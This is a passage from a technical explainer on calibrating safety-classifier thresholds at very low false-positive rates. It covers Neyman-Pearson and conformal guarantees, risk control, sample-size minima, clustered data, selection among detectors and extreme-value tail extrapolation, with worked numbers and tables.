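Tong and colleagues also designed a plot for making that measurement, the NP-ROC band. An ordinary ROC curve plots empirical rates, so a threshold read off it can miss its target, and the previous section showed how often this happens. The horizontal axis of an NP-ROC band instead shows an upper bound on the true FPR that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the vertical axis shows a range for the detection rate.

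Drawing the band requires splitting the harmful examples too, half for training and half held out. The horizontal position of each threshold T(k) is the smallest α with v(k) ≤ δ, which is the exact binomial bound. The position of T(k) among the held-out harmful scores gives lower and upper bounds on the detection rate by a similar binomial argument, and the true rate lies between them with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

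In one simulation, they used the bands to compare two classifiers, each with a single feature. Both features had mean 0 and variance 1 for harmless items and mean 1 for harmful ones, but the variance for harmful items was 1 for the first feature and 6 for the second. With 1,000 data points and δ = 10%, the bands favoured the second classifier for α below 5%. Under the true distributions, the first classifier has the higher AUROC (0.76 against 0.65), but at an FPR of 1 in 1,000 it catches only about 2% of harmful items. The second catches about 20%, because more of its harmful items score very high.

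Tong and colleagues also recommend using the bands to choose α. In data on the onset of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations, they used α to cap the rate of missed onsets. The band for a random forest suggested a cap of about 20% to keep the false-alarm rate below 40%. However, the bounds hold for each threshold separately, so an operator who picks the most attractive point after seeing the whole band loses the stated guarantee. Choosing α on one data set and calibrating on another avoids this problem.

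### Repeating, adapting or avoiding the split

Harmless examples held out for the threshold are not available for training. Researchers have tried three ways to reduce this loss.

Tong and colleagues repeated the random split several times, trained a classifier on each, and took a majority vote. In simulations with α and δ at 5%, going from one split to 15 lowered the average miss rate of AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, from 24.4% to 23.1%. The miss rate of logistic regression hardly changed. Stability improved more clearly, with the standard deviation of AdaBoost's miss rate falling from 6.2 to 3.8 percentage points. The true FPR also exceeded the target less often, but the proof covers only a single split. A weaker bound holds for the vote. Its FPR is at most twice the average FPR of the classifiers, because at least half of them must flag an item for the vote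 to flag it.

Tong, Xia and colleagues kept a single split but used the data to choose its proportions. Their adaptive scheme tries training shares from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, estimates the miss rate for each by cross-validation on the harmful examples, and keeps the share with the lowest estimate. In simulations with 100 examples of the class whose error they capped, this clearly lowered the miss rate compared with an even split, and it helped much more than repeated splitting did. The advantage faded as the sample grew to 500.

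The adaptive scheme weakens the guarantee, as they acknowledge, because the violation probability may exceed δ if the operator chooses the share afresh on every data set and then calibrates on the same data. They suggest choosing the share once and treating it as fixed for all other data sets. The guarantee still doesn't cover the data set used to choose the share, so a careful operator would choose it on data not used for calibration.

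Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers*, do not split the data. Their classifier, eLDA, uses every example to train a linear score, and it also assumes normal distributions with a shared covariance matrix. Under that assumption, they calculate how far the estimated threshold is likely to fall from the ideal one, then raise the estimated threshold enough to cover the error with probability close to 1 − δ. The shortfall from 1 − δ shrinks as the sample grows, but it depends on an unknown constant, so the guarantee is not exact for a given sample size.

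In a test with 50 examples per class, three features, α = 5% and δ = 10%, the detection rate was 55% with eLDA and 39% with the umbrella algorithm. The umbrella algorithm needs at least 45 held-out harmless examples at these settings, which leaves five harmless examples for training. A third method, which splits the data but uses the same normal model as eLDA to set its threshold, reached 24%. Wang and colleagues also report that eLDA controlled the capped error better than its competitors on spam data that were far from normally distributed.

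Unlike these small medical and simulated samples, safety classifier datasets usually contain plenty of harmless messages and few harmful ones. The umbrella algorithm already uses all the harmful examples for training, so avoiding the split would gain little. It would also make the threshold depend on the normal model far into the tail, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for a target false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

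## What does the conformal method guarantee?

The conformal method guarantees that the FPR is at most α on average over calibration sets. This is weaker than the Neyman–Pearson guarantee, which limits the chance of drawing a calibration set that gives an FPR above α to δ, but it allows a lower threshold. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s, mainly to put margins of error around predictions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the version for detectors, which needs only a score and a set of clean examples.

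### The conformal p-value

Let s(x) be the score of a new item x. Its conformal p-value compares that score with the n harmless calibration scores:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the new item itself. With 9,999 calibration examples, an item that outscores them all has a p-value of 1 in 10,000, and an item that outscores all but 49 has a p-value of 50 in 10,000. The operator flags x when p(x) ≤ α.

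The p-value shows only how rarely harmless emails score as high as this one. As Bista and colleagues stress, it is not the probability that the email is phishing or that it is legitimate. If 1 message in 100,000 is harmful, a message with a p-value of 1 in 1,000 is still almost certainly harmless.

The proof that this rule controls the FPR needs only exchangeability and a score function fixed before calibration. Suppose x is harmless and no scores tie. Then (n + 1) × p(x) is its place in the combined ranking, counted from the top, and exchangeability makes all n + 1 places equally likely. Let ℓ be (n + 1)α rounded down to a whole number. The rule flags x exactly when x takes one of the top ℓ places, so

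P(p(x) ≤ α) = ℓ / (n + 1) ≤ α.

When scores tie, the formula ranks the new item last in its tied group, which can only raise its p-value and make a false alarm less likely.

This rule also sets the threshold at an order statistic. An item ranks in the top ℓ when it scores above the ℓ-th highest calibration score, so the threshold is T(n + 1 − ℓ), which has ℓ − 1 calibration scores above it. A tuned threshold nearly always has exactly one more calibration score above it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* describes the general procedure as tuning at a slightly stricter level, which is 9.91% for 1,000 examples and a target of 10%.

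Such a small change cannot prevent many false alarms by itself. Bista and colleagues compared the two approaches on their fine-tuned phishing filter with a target false-positive rate of 1%. They tuned one threshold on 1,705 legitimate emails and calibrated the conformal threshold on 2,000 different ones. Per 10,000 emails, 2% of them phishing, the tuned threshold gave 83 false alarms and the conformal one gave 58, a reduction of 25 with a 95% interval of 10 to 43. But the Beta law predicts an average reduction of only about 5, with a standard deviation of about 33 due to the random draw of the two calibration sets. Their interval accounts for variation in the test emails but not in the calibration sets, so most of the reduction may have been luck.

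### Three thresholds from the same data

With 10,000 harmless examples and a target of 1 in 1,000, (n + 1)α is 10.001, so ℓ = 10 and the conformal threshold is T(9991). Its true FPR follows a Beta(10, 9991) distribution. The table compares this threshold with the ones from validation tuning and the Neyman–Pearson rule at δ = 5%.

| Rule | Calibration scores above the threshold | Mean true FPR, per 1,000 | Chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000 | Chance of exceeding 1.5 in 1,000 | Rate that 1 calibration set in 20 exceeds, per 1,000 |
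|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation tuning | 10 | 1.1 | 58% | 12% | 1.7 |
| Conformal | 9 | just under 1.0 | 46% | 7% | 1.6 |
| Neyman–Pearson | 4 | 0.5 | 2.9% | 0.09% | 0.9 |

The conformal rule removes the bias of a tuned threshold but leaves nearly all of the spread.

That matters less if the operator will use many calibration sets. Suppose a service recalibrates every week on 10,000 fresh examples. Over 52 weeks, the weeks with a high FPR and those with a low FPR largely cancel out, and the year's FPR falls between about 0.91 and 1.09 in 1,000 with 95% probability. The marginal guarantee is then enough to plan a year's review budget. The Neyman–Pearson rule would use only half of that budget and miss more of the harmful messages.

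A company that sells a detector to 500 customers, each with their own calibration set, would also have an overall FPR close to the target, but about 35 of those customers would have an FPR more than 1.5 times the target. A calibration-conditional guarantee suits an operator who makes a promise about one threshold, or who cannot review more false positives than planned. It requires independent calibration examples, as Bates and colleagues point out, while the marginal guarantee requires only exchangeable ones.

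A busy service has a third option, which is to monitor the flag rate after deployment and correct the threshold if needed. At 10 million messages a day, the service can use one day's flag rate to estimate the threshold's actual false-positive rate to within about 0.02 in 1,000, provided that the share of harmful messages is far below the target rate. If the threshold's rate is too high by chance, the service can replace it after about a day. The conditional guarantee is more useful where traffic is low, or where even one day of excess false alarms would do damage.

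### Calibration-conditional p-values

Bates and colleagues get the stronger guarantee by correcting the p-value. The tail shares of the n calibration examples behave like n uniform random points between 0 and 1, and U(j) is the j-th smallest of them. Flagging every item with a p-value of at most j/(n + 1) puts the threshold at the j-th highest calibration score, so the true FPR is U(j). The average of U(j) is j/(n + 1), so the ordinary p-value is right on average. The corrected p-value replaces j/(n + 1) with a larger number b(j), chosen so that U(j) rarely exceeds it.

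The pointwise correction sets each b(j) separately to the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(j, n + 1 − j), the distribution of U(j). With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, b(5) is 0.92 in 1,000 and b(6) is 1.05 in 1,000, so an operator with a target of 1 in 1,000 flags items with an ordinary p-value of up to 5/10,001. The threshold is then the fifth-highest calibration score, the same as under the Neyman–Pearson rule.

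The two rules agree for every n, α and δ because b(j) ≤ α means that U(j) exceeds α with probability at most δ. That probability is the umbrella algorithm's v(k), where k = n + 1 − j.

The pointwise correction covers one target rate chosen in advance. Some operators need several. Bista and colleagues send emails with p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and block anything lower automatically. A uniform correction chooses the numbers b(1) ≤ … ≤ b(n) so that

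P(U(1) ≤ b(1), …, U(n) ≤ b(n)) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the corrected p-values keep the FPR at or below α for every target rate α simultaneously. The operator can therefore run several tiers, or pick α after seeing the data.

Covering every rate reduces detection somewhat. With the same 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, Bates and colleagues' formula based on the generalized Simes inequality allows two calibration scores above the threshold instead of four, which lowers the mean FPR to 0.3 in 1,000. Part of this loss remains however large the calibration set becomes, because with their recommended setting the Simes correction uses at most about three quarters of the permitted FPR.

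They therefore prefer a correction found by simulation. The joint distribution of U(1), …, U(n) does not depend on the detector, so a computer can draw many sets of n uniform points and search for tighter numbers that still hold in a fraction 1 − δ of the draws. This takes a few seconds for 10,000 examples. The resulting correction matches the Simes correction at the smallest p-values and uses nearly the whole permitted false-positive rate when the calibration set is large.

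### Why p-values from one calibration set are dependent

If a calibration set contains few high scores by chance, every new message gets a lower p-value than it should. The p-values of two harmless messages therefore tend to be low together, even when the messages are unrelated. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation is exactly 1/(n + 2), and that it stays the same when any function is applied to both p-values, such as whether they fall below α.

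With 10,000 calibration examples this is only about 1 in 10,000, but its effect is large because a day of 10 million messages contains about 50 trillion pairs. If false alarms were independent, their daily count at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a standard deviation of 100. The shared calibration set raises it to about 3,160, which is the standard deviation of the Beta law multiplied by 10 million messages.

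Tests that pool many p-values can fail badly as a result. Fisher's combination test, which assumes independent p-values, adds up their logarithms to decide whether a batch contains any outlier. An operator might use it to check whether anything in an account's history looks wrong. Bates and colleagues calculate that when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm on 20.5% of clean batches. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate exceeds 71.7%.

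Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of different messages are independent, but ordinary conformal p-values may all be too low. Calibration-conditional p-values are also independent once the set is fixed, and with probability at least 1 − δ they are not too low, so an operator can safely use them in any procedure that assumes independence.

### Reviewing a batch

When reviewers receive a day's messages as a batch, they may care less about the FPR than about how much of their reading is spent on harmless ones. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged items that are harmless, with the share counted as zero when nothing is flagged. Limiting the FDR puts a lower bound on average precision, and the operator doesn't need to know how common attacks are.

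The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by letting the batch set its own threshold. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest r for which the r-th satisfies

r-th lowest p-value ≤ target FDR × r / m.

It then flags the r items with the lowest p-values. For a p-value cut-off t, at most about m × t harmless items should fall below t by chance. If r items fall below t in total, the fraction of them that are false alarms is roughly m × t / r. The procedure uses the highest cut-off that keeps this estimate within the target, so it flags more items on a day with many attacks.

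Dependence among the p-values could invalidate this argument, but Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have a form of positive dependence for which earlier work had shown the procedure to be valid. The FDR is at most the target FDR multiplied by the share of harmless items in the batch. Like the conformal FPR, this FDR is an average over calibration sets.

When harm is very rare, a procedure can meet that average target and still be useless. Suppose the service with 100 harmful messages among 10 million has 10,000 calibration examples, a target FDR of 50% and a detector that scores every harmful message above the whole calibration set. On average, about 1,000 harmless messages will also score that high. The lowest possible p-value is 1/10,001, so the procedure needs about 2,000 messages at that value before it can flag them. On most calibration sets it flags nothing. On about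 15% of them, more than 1,900 harmless messages reach the lowest value, and the procedure flags at least 2,000 messages, of which at most 100 are harmful. The FDR still meets its target because the cases with no flags count as zero in the average.

The procedure works better on a smaller and more suspicious batch, such as 1,000 messages escalated by a first filter. In such a batch, a single message that scores higher than 10,000 calibration examples is enough for a flag. The calibration set must consist of harmless messages that the same filter escalated, because ordinary harmless traffic would not be exchangeable with the harmless messages in the batch.

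Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on seven public data sets, with outliers making up 10% of each test batch, a target FDR of 20% and δ = 10%. They also estimated the share of harmless items and used it to loosen the threshold, so that the procedure used more of the allowed FDR. The table shows results for three of the data sets.

| Data set | FDR exceeded by 1 calibration set in 10, ordinary p-values | Same, conditional p-values | Detection rate, ordinary p-values | Detection rate, conditional p-values |
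|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit-card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |

The stronger guarantee barely reduced the number of detections where outliers were easy to detect. On the digits data, which had only about 1,100 calibration examples, it reduced detections by three quarters.

### Losses other than false alarms

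Researchers have extended both kinds of guarantee from error rates to general losses. A loss measures how badly the system did on one item at a given threshold, and the risk is the average loss over future items. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, the risk on harmless traffic is the FPR. An operator might instead assign a loss of 1 to wrongly suspending an account and 0.05 to wrongly delaying a message.

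*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that keeps the risk at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold, then chooses the lowest threshold at which the bound is below α and stays below α at every higher threshold. The bound only has to be valid at each threshold separately, provided that raising the threshold never increases the loss. Under that condition, the risk can exceed α only if the chosen threshold is lower than the one where the true risk equals α. This requires the bound at that point to be below the true risk, which happens with probability at most δ.

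For a loss of 0 or 1, they advise always using the exact binomial bound. For false alarms, this bound gives the Neyman–Pearson rule again, which allows four scores above the threshold in the running example. They note that the result is a classical tolerance region, which statisticians have used since the 1940s. Losses between 0 and 1 need more general bounds, such as the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which multiplies the binomial probability by e ≈ 2.718 where that is tighter than its other term. An operator who used this bound for false alarms could allow only three scores above the threshold instead of four.

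Conformal risk control gives the average version. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the lowest threshold at which

(total calibration loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. The rule in effect assumes that the next item will turn out as badly as possible. For false alarms B is 1, so the number of false alarms plus one may be at most (n + 1)α. This is the conformal threshold, with nine scores above it. In one of their tests, the loss was the share of polyp pixels that a medical-imaging model missed, with a target of 10% and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the risk averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the average was on target while many single splits were not.

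This method also needs a loss that never rises with the threshold. The share of flags that are false can rise, because a higher threshold can remove a correct flag and leave the wrong ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that without this property the true risk can come arbitrarily close to B. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one, which is overly conservative unless the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with smoothing out the rises in the average loss instead. Smoothing the average gives a lower curve, but this approach compares the curve directly with α, without the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two steps. A monotone loss makes the chosen threshold stable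 when one example is left out, and that stability gives the guarantee, so other stable procedures can have guarantees too.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops the monotonicity requirement and still controls the risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The method takes a list of candidate settings fixed in advance and tests the hypothesis that each one's risk exceeds α. A multiple-testing procedure keeps the probability of wrongly clearing any setting to at most δ, so the operator can then choose any cleared setting. A setting can combine several numbers, such as the thresholds of a fast first filter and a more compute-intensive second one, and the method can control several risks at once.

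The choice of multiple-testing procedure matters a great deal at low false-positive rates. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 harmless calibration examples and δ = 5%, a threshold passes for a target false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 only if no calibration score lies above it. Fixed-sequence testing starts at the highest threshold, tests each one at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. In the same example, thresholds pass with up to four scores above them, so the procedure gives the same threshold as the Neyman–Pearson rule, to within the spacing of the candidates. The operator has to fix the order of the tests without looking at the calibration data. Highest to lowest is the obvious order for a single threshold, but pairs of thresholds have no obvious order, and *Learn then Test* suggests learning one from a separate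 part of the data.

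## How many harmless examples are needed?

For a target rate of 1 in 10,000 and δ = 5%, the Neyman–Pearson method needs at least 29,956 harmless calibration examples. The conformal method needs at least 9,999. Each figure is the smallest number of examples for which the highest calibration score, T(n), is a safe threshold. It is enough to check T(n) because if it is too low, every other calibration score is too.

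The true FPR of T(n) exceeds α with probability (1 − α)^n, the chance that no example falls in the top share α of harmless traffic. The Neyman–Pearson method requires this to be at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

The conformal method requires only that a new harmless message outscore all n examples with probability at most α. That probability is 1/(n + 1), so

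n ≥ 1/α − 1.

| Target α | Conformal | Neyman–Pearson, δ = 5% | Neyman–Pearson, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra examples, because the minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many. The minimum also applies separately to every group with its own guarantee, so a service that promises 1 in 10,000 in each of ten languages needs 29,956 examples in each. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which sets thresholds for content moderation and agent safety, caps the error rate among the items that a threshold selects. Each candidate threshold therefore has its own sample size, and for a cap of 5% with δ = 10%, the method skips any candidate that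 selects fewer than 45 calibration examples.

### Below the minimum

A conformal p-value computed from n harmless examples is never below 1/(n + 1). If that minimum is above the target false-positive rate, no message can have a p-value low enough to be flagged, so the only valid rule flags nothing. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI agents' models of the world, sets the threshold to infinity in this case.

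A more sophisticated method would not help unless it made further assumptions. Suppose an operator has 1,000 examples and a target false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and just over 0.1% of harmless traffic comes from toxicologists whose questions score higher than everything else. There is a 37% chance that the examples include no toxicologists, in which case the operator has no sign that they exist. Their scores might be above any threshold the operator chooses, so a method that promises 95% confidence for every possible score distribution cannot set a threshold from these examples. Assumptions about the shape of the tail can make it possible to set one, as the next section explains.

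*CRC-Screen* (2026) has the same problem with false negatives. It screens orders for synthetic DNA and caps the share of hazardous sequences it misses. With too few hazardous examples, it can meet the cap only by flagging every order. The lowest cap that about 55 examples can support is 1.77%, roughly 18 times the target of 1 in 1,000.

Researchers still report results at false-positive rates too low to guarantee with the data they have. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares six monitors that read either a language model's text or its internal activations. Their thresholds were set for an FPR of 1% using 51 safe trajectories, each a prompt and the model's response. At that rate, the conformal method needs at least 99 examples and the Neyman–Pearson method needs at least 299. With 51 examples, the lowest FPR that can be guaranteed is 1.9% on average, or 5.7% with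 95% confidence.

On 483 other safe trajectories, the monitors' FPRs ranged from 0.2% to 6.8%, and five of the six were above 1%. One probe and one text monitor each caught 92.8% of harmful responses, but the probe's FPR was 6.8% and the text monitor's was 0.2%. A table of detection rates "at 1% FPR" would have made them look equal. Guan and colleagues reported the actual FPR beside each detection rate and warned that 51 examples allow only coarse control of the FPR.

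### Working above the minimum

An operator with exactly 29,956 examples gets a valid but poor threshold for 1 in 10,000. The threshold depends on a single score, so one odd message can move it a long way. The true FPR averages a third of the permitted rate, and for one calibration set in 20 it is below 2% of the permitted rate. The stronger detector from the earlier example, whose harmful scores have mean 4, would catch 61% of harmful messages if it used the whole permitted rate, about 50% if it used a third, and only 26% with that unlucky calibration set. At the conformal minimum, the average FPR matches the target, but one calibration set in 20 gives an FPR of about three times the target or more.

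Above the minimum number of examples, the important quantity is again nα, the expected number of false alarms in the calibration set at the target rate. The table shows how much of the permitted rate the Neyman–Pearson rule uses on average when δ = 5%.

| nα | Scores above the threshold | Share of permitted rate used | Examples for 1 in 1,000 | Examples for 1 in 10,000 | Examples for 1 in 100,000 |
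|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (minimum) | 0 | 33% | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 50% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 30 | 20 | 70% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 100 | 83 | 84% | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 947 | 95% | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |

For large samples, the Neyman–Pearson rule leaves a share of about 1.6/√(nα) of the allowed false-positive rate unused, so halving that share takes four times as many harmless examples. The conformal rule uses nearly the whole allowed rate on average, but its actual rate varies from one sample to another, and halving that spread also takes four times as many examples.

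Only the highest scores affect the threshold. Where harm is rare, an operator can therefore score 10 million ordinary messages and have reviewers check only the top few hundred.

Bista and colleagues measured the effect of sample size on their phishing filter at a 1% target. The mean FPR was 0.6% at every size, while its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.2 with 1,000. They report no spread with 2,000 emails, but that was their entire calibration set, so every repetition used the same data. Under the Beta law, the FPR would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points across independent sets of 2,000. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate emails, which is nα = 10.

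### Messages from the same user

These counts assume independent examples. A nurse's twentieth question about drug doses adds less information about harmless traffic than a first message from someone new. Survey statisticians measure the loss with Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, discusses for AI evaluations:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

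Here m is the number of messages per user, and ρ is the correlation between two messages from the same user. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For rare false alarms, the relevant correlation is between flags, and it almost equals the probability that the detector flags a user's second harmless message given that it flagged the first.

Suppose an operator collects 100,000 harmless messages, 20 from each of 5,000 users, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the set is equivalent to about 34,500 independent messages. For a target false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, nα drops from 10 to about 3.4, barely above the minimum. If ρ were 1, the set would be equivalent to only 5,000 independent messages, too few for either method. Collecting one message from each of 100,000 users would avoid this reduction in effective sample size.

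The loss varies widely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured it for language-model benchmarks whose questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, so the questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%. These results are for average scores, and rare flags may cluster more or less.

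The design effect corrects a variance, so the exact formulas become approximate when they use the effective sample size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals based on normal approximations can fail on small clustered data sets even after such a correction. A calibration set with ten flagged messages is small for this purpose, however many unflagged messages it contains.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives a conformal method with an exact guarantee. Each of K calibration users gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among that user's messages. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an imaginary message with an infinitely high score. The threshold is the lowest score with a total weight of at most α, the target FPR, above it. The imaginary message's weight alone exceeds α unless K is at least 1/α − 1, so a target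 of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 users, however many messages each has sent. With 100,000 users and no ties between different users' scores, the average FPR at that target is between 0.8 and 1 in 10,000.

That guarantee applies to a message from a new user. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to users whose earlier messages the operator has already seen. The guarantee also weights every user equally, so the false-positive rate over all traffic will be higher if heavy users have higher false-positive rates than other users.

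Near-duplicates, such as form letters, retries and automated requests, need the same treatment. If every text in a set of 100,000 appears in four almost identical versions with almost identical scores, the set provides about as much information as 25,000 distinct messages. Bista and colleagues removed emails with identical text by comparing hashes, short codes computed from each email's body, but this method misses copies that differ by even one word. Deleting duplicates from the calibration set also underrepresents a form letter that appears thousands of times in live traffic. Keeping the copies and treating them as one cluster avoids this. All members of a cluster should go together into either training or calibration, since otherwise the classifier will have trained on near-copies of its calibration examples.

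### Choosing among detectors

Suppose a team calibrates 20 detectors on the same harmless examples, each with δ = 5%, and deploys the one that catches the most harmful messages. If the detectors' errors were independent, at least one would exceed its target FPR with probability 64%. The team is also more likely to pick such a detector, because a threshold that is too low by luck catches more harmful messages. Detectors scored on the same messages tend to err together, so the real risk is probably smaller than 64%, but the team can no longer claim that it is 5%.

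The team can restore the guarantee with a Bonferroni correction, which follows from the union bound. It calibrates each of the 20 detectors at δ/20 and can then choose any of them. Since 0.05/20 equals 0.05², the minimum sample exactly doubles before rounding, to about 59,900 examples for a target of 1 in 10,000. With 400 candidates, it would triple. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) applies the same correction to 50 thresholds, with 1,250 calibration examples and δ = 10%. The lowest rate it can certify is about 0.5%, compared with 0.18% for one threshold fixed in advance.

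For the conformal guarantee, the union bound divides α instead of δ, which requires far more harmless examples. *Dual-Frontier* describes calibrating each of m candidate detectors at α/m. With 20 candidates, the minimum for a target false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 rises from 9,999 examples to 199,999. Under either guarantee, the team must fix the list of candidates before looking at the calibration data.

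Choosing a detector on some of the harmless examples and calibrating it on the rest often uses more of the permitted false-positive rate than a union bound does. With 100,000 examples, 20 detectors and a target of 1 in 10,000, the union bound leaves one score above the threshold and uses 20% of the permitted rate, while splitting the examples in half uses 40%. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) describes this split and an alternative that adjusts α for the selection bias. The bias is small when the logarithm of the number of candidates is far below n, but a bias that hardly matters at an error rate of 10% can still be larger than 1 in 10,000. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) lets the choice vary from item to item, provided that the rule for choosing does not depend on the calibration data.

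*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) shows that certifying a system that suppresses false alarms in intensive care takes more data when there are more candidate rules. On one data set, certifying a risk of at most 5% in every run took 4,000 events with 885 candidate rules and 2,000 with 59. With 59 candidates, no amount of data would have been enough to certify a 1% limit, because the rules' risk was already above 1% at the smallest useful volume of suppressed alarms.

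*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) uses a classifier with two thresholds that leaves items scoring between them undecided, so the operator must search over many pairs of thresholds. The method avoids counting these candidate pairs. It relates them all to one martingale, a random process whose expected next value is always its current one, and uses the exact probability that this process ever crosses a given level to bound the chance that any bad pair passes. Rava and Gang tested the method on recidivism data with error limits of 25%, far above the rates a safety classifier needs.

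Teams can also gradually weaken the guarantee by calibrating each new version of a detector on the same examples and keeping whichever version looks best.

### Checking a claimed rate

A buyer who wants to verify a vendor's claimed FPR of 1 in 10,000 needs a fresh set of harmless examples. By the rule of three, about 30,000 independent examples without a false alarm would support the claim with 95% confidence. But a detector with half the claimed rate would fail that test 78% of the time. A larger test can allow a few false alarms and still support the claim.

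| False alarms allowed | Test examples needed for 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a detector with half the claimed rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |
| 20 | 291,000 | 94% |

The buyer must fix the test size and the number of false positives allowed in advance, because adding examples until the result looks good is also a form of selection. For a claim of 1 in 100,000, every test size is ten times larger than for 1 in 10,000. On live traffic, reviewers need to read only the flagged messages to count false positives.

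Ordinary benchmarks are far too small to establish very low false-positive rates. According to *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), 500 examples without an error show only that the error rate is at most 0.5%, with 90% confidence. In Guan and colleagues' comparison, the text monitor with an FPR of 0.2% raised one false alarm on 483 safe trajectories. Considered alone, that result supports an upper bound of just under 1% with 95% confidence. If a buyer picked that monitor as the best of six after seeing the results, the union bound raises the limit to 1.4%.

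## Can a threshold be set beyond the highest score observed?

A threshold can be set beyond the highest score observed, but only with an assumption about the upper tail of the score distribution. Suppose an operator has 10,000 harmless calibration examples and a target false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. A threshold at the highest calibration score has only a 9.5% chance of meeting that target. A threshold that reliably meets it has to be higher, and the data alone can't determine how much higher.

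At any target well below 1/n, a small group of high scorers, like the toxicologists in the previous section, can be common enough to push the false-positive rate above the target and still be missing from the sample. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) argue in their review of the field, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, that any guarantee about regions without data needs extra assumptions. Extreme value theory makes the fairly mild assumption that the tail continues in one of a small family of shapes.

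### The generalized Pareto tail

Take a high score u, the cut, which serves only for fitting and not for flagging. Keep the scores above the cut and subtract u from each to get the excesses. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, says that for most familiar distributions the excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises towards the highest possible score:

P(score > u + y, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

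The scale β is positive and sets the unit of distance. The shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out:

- If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/β), an exponential tail. Each further step of 2.3β divides the share of remaining scores by ten.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. With ξ = 0.1, doubling an already very large excess divides the share beyond it by about 1,000, however large the excess was.
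- If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u + β/|ξ|.

The theorem does for high scores roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. It is also only a limit result, and it doesn't specify how high the cut must be for the approximation to be good.

### Peaks over threshold

The standard way to use the theorem is the peaks-over-threshold procedure:

1. Choose the cut. Sort the n harmless scores and set u = T(n − k), which leaves k scores above it. A lower cut gives more excesses to fit, but the approximation is worse there.
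2. Fit ξ and β to the k excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable.
3. Extrapolate. About k/n of harmless traffic scores above the cut. Multiplying k/n by the formula above, setting the product equal to α and solving for y gives

   threshold = u + (β/ξ) × [(k/(nα))^ξ − 1],

   or u + β × ln(k/(nα)) if ξ = 0.
4. Check the fit. Repeat the procedure with other cuts and see whether ξ and the threshold stay about the same. Then try an extrapolation whose answer is observable, such as from the top 10% to a rate of 1 in 1,000, and count how many fresh harmless scores exceed the result.

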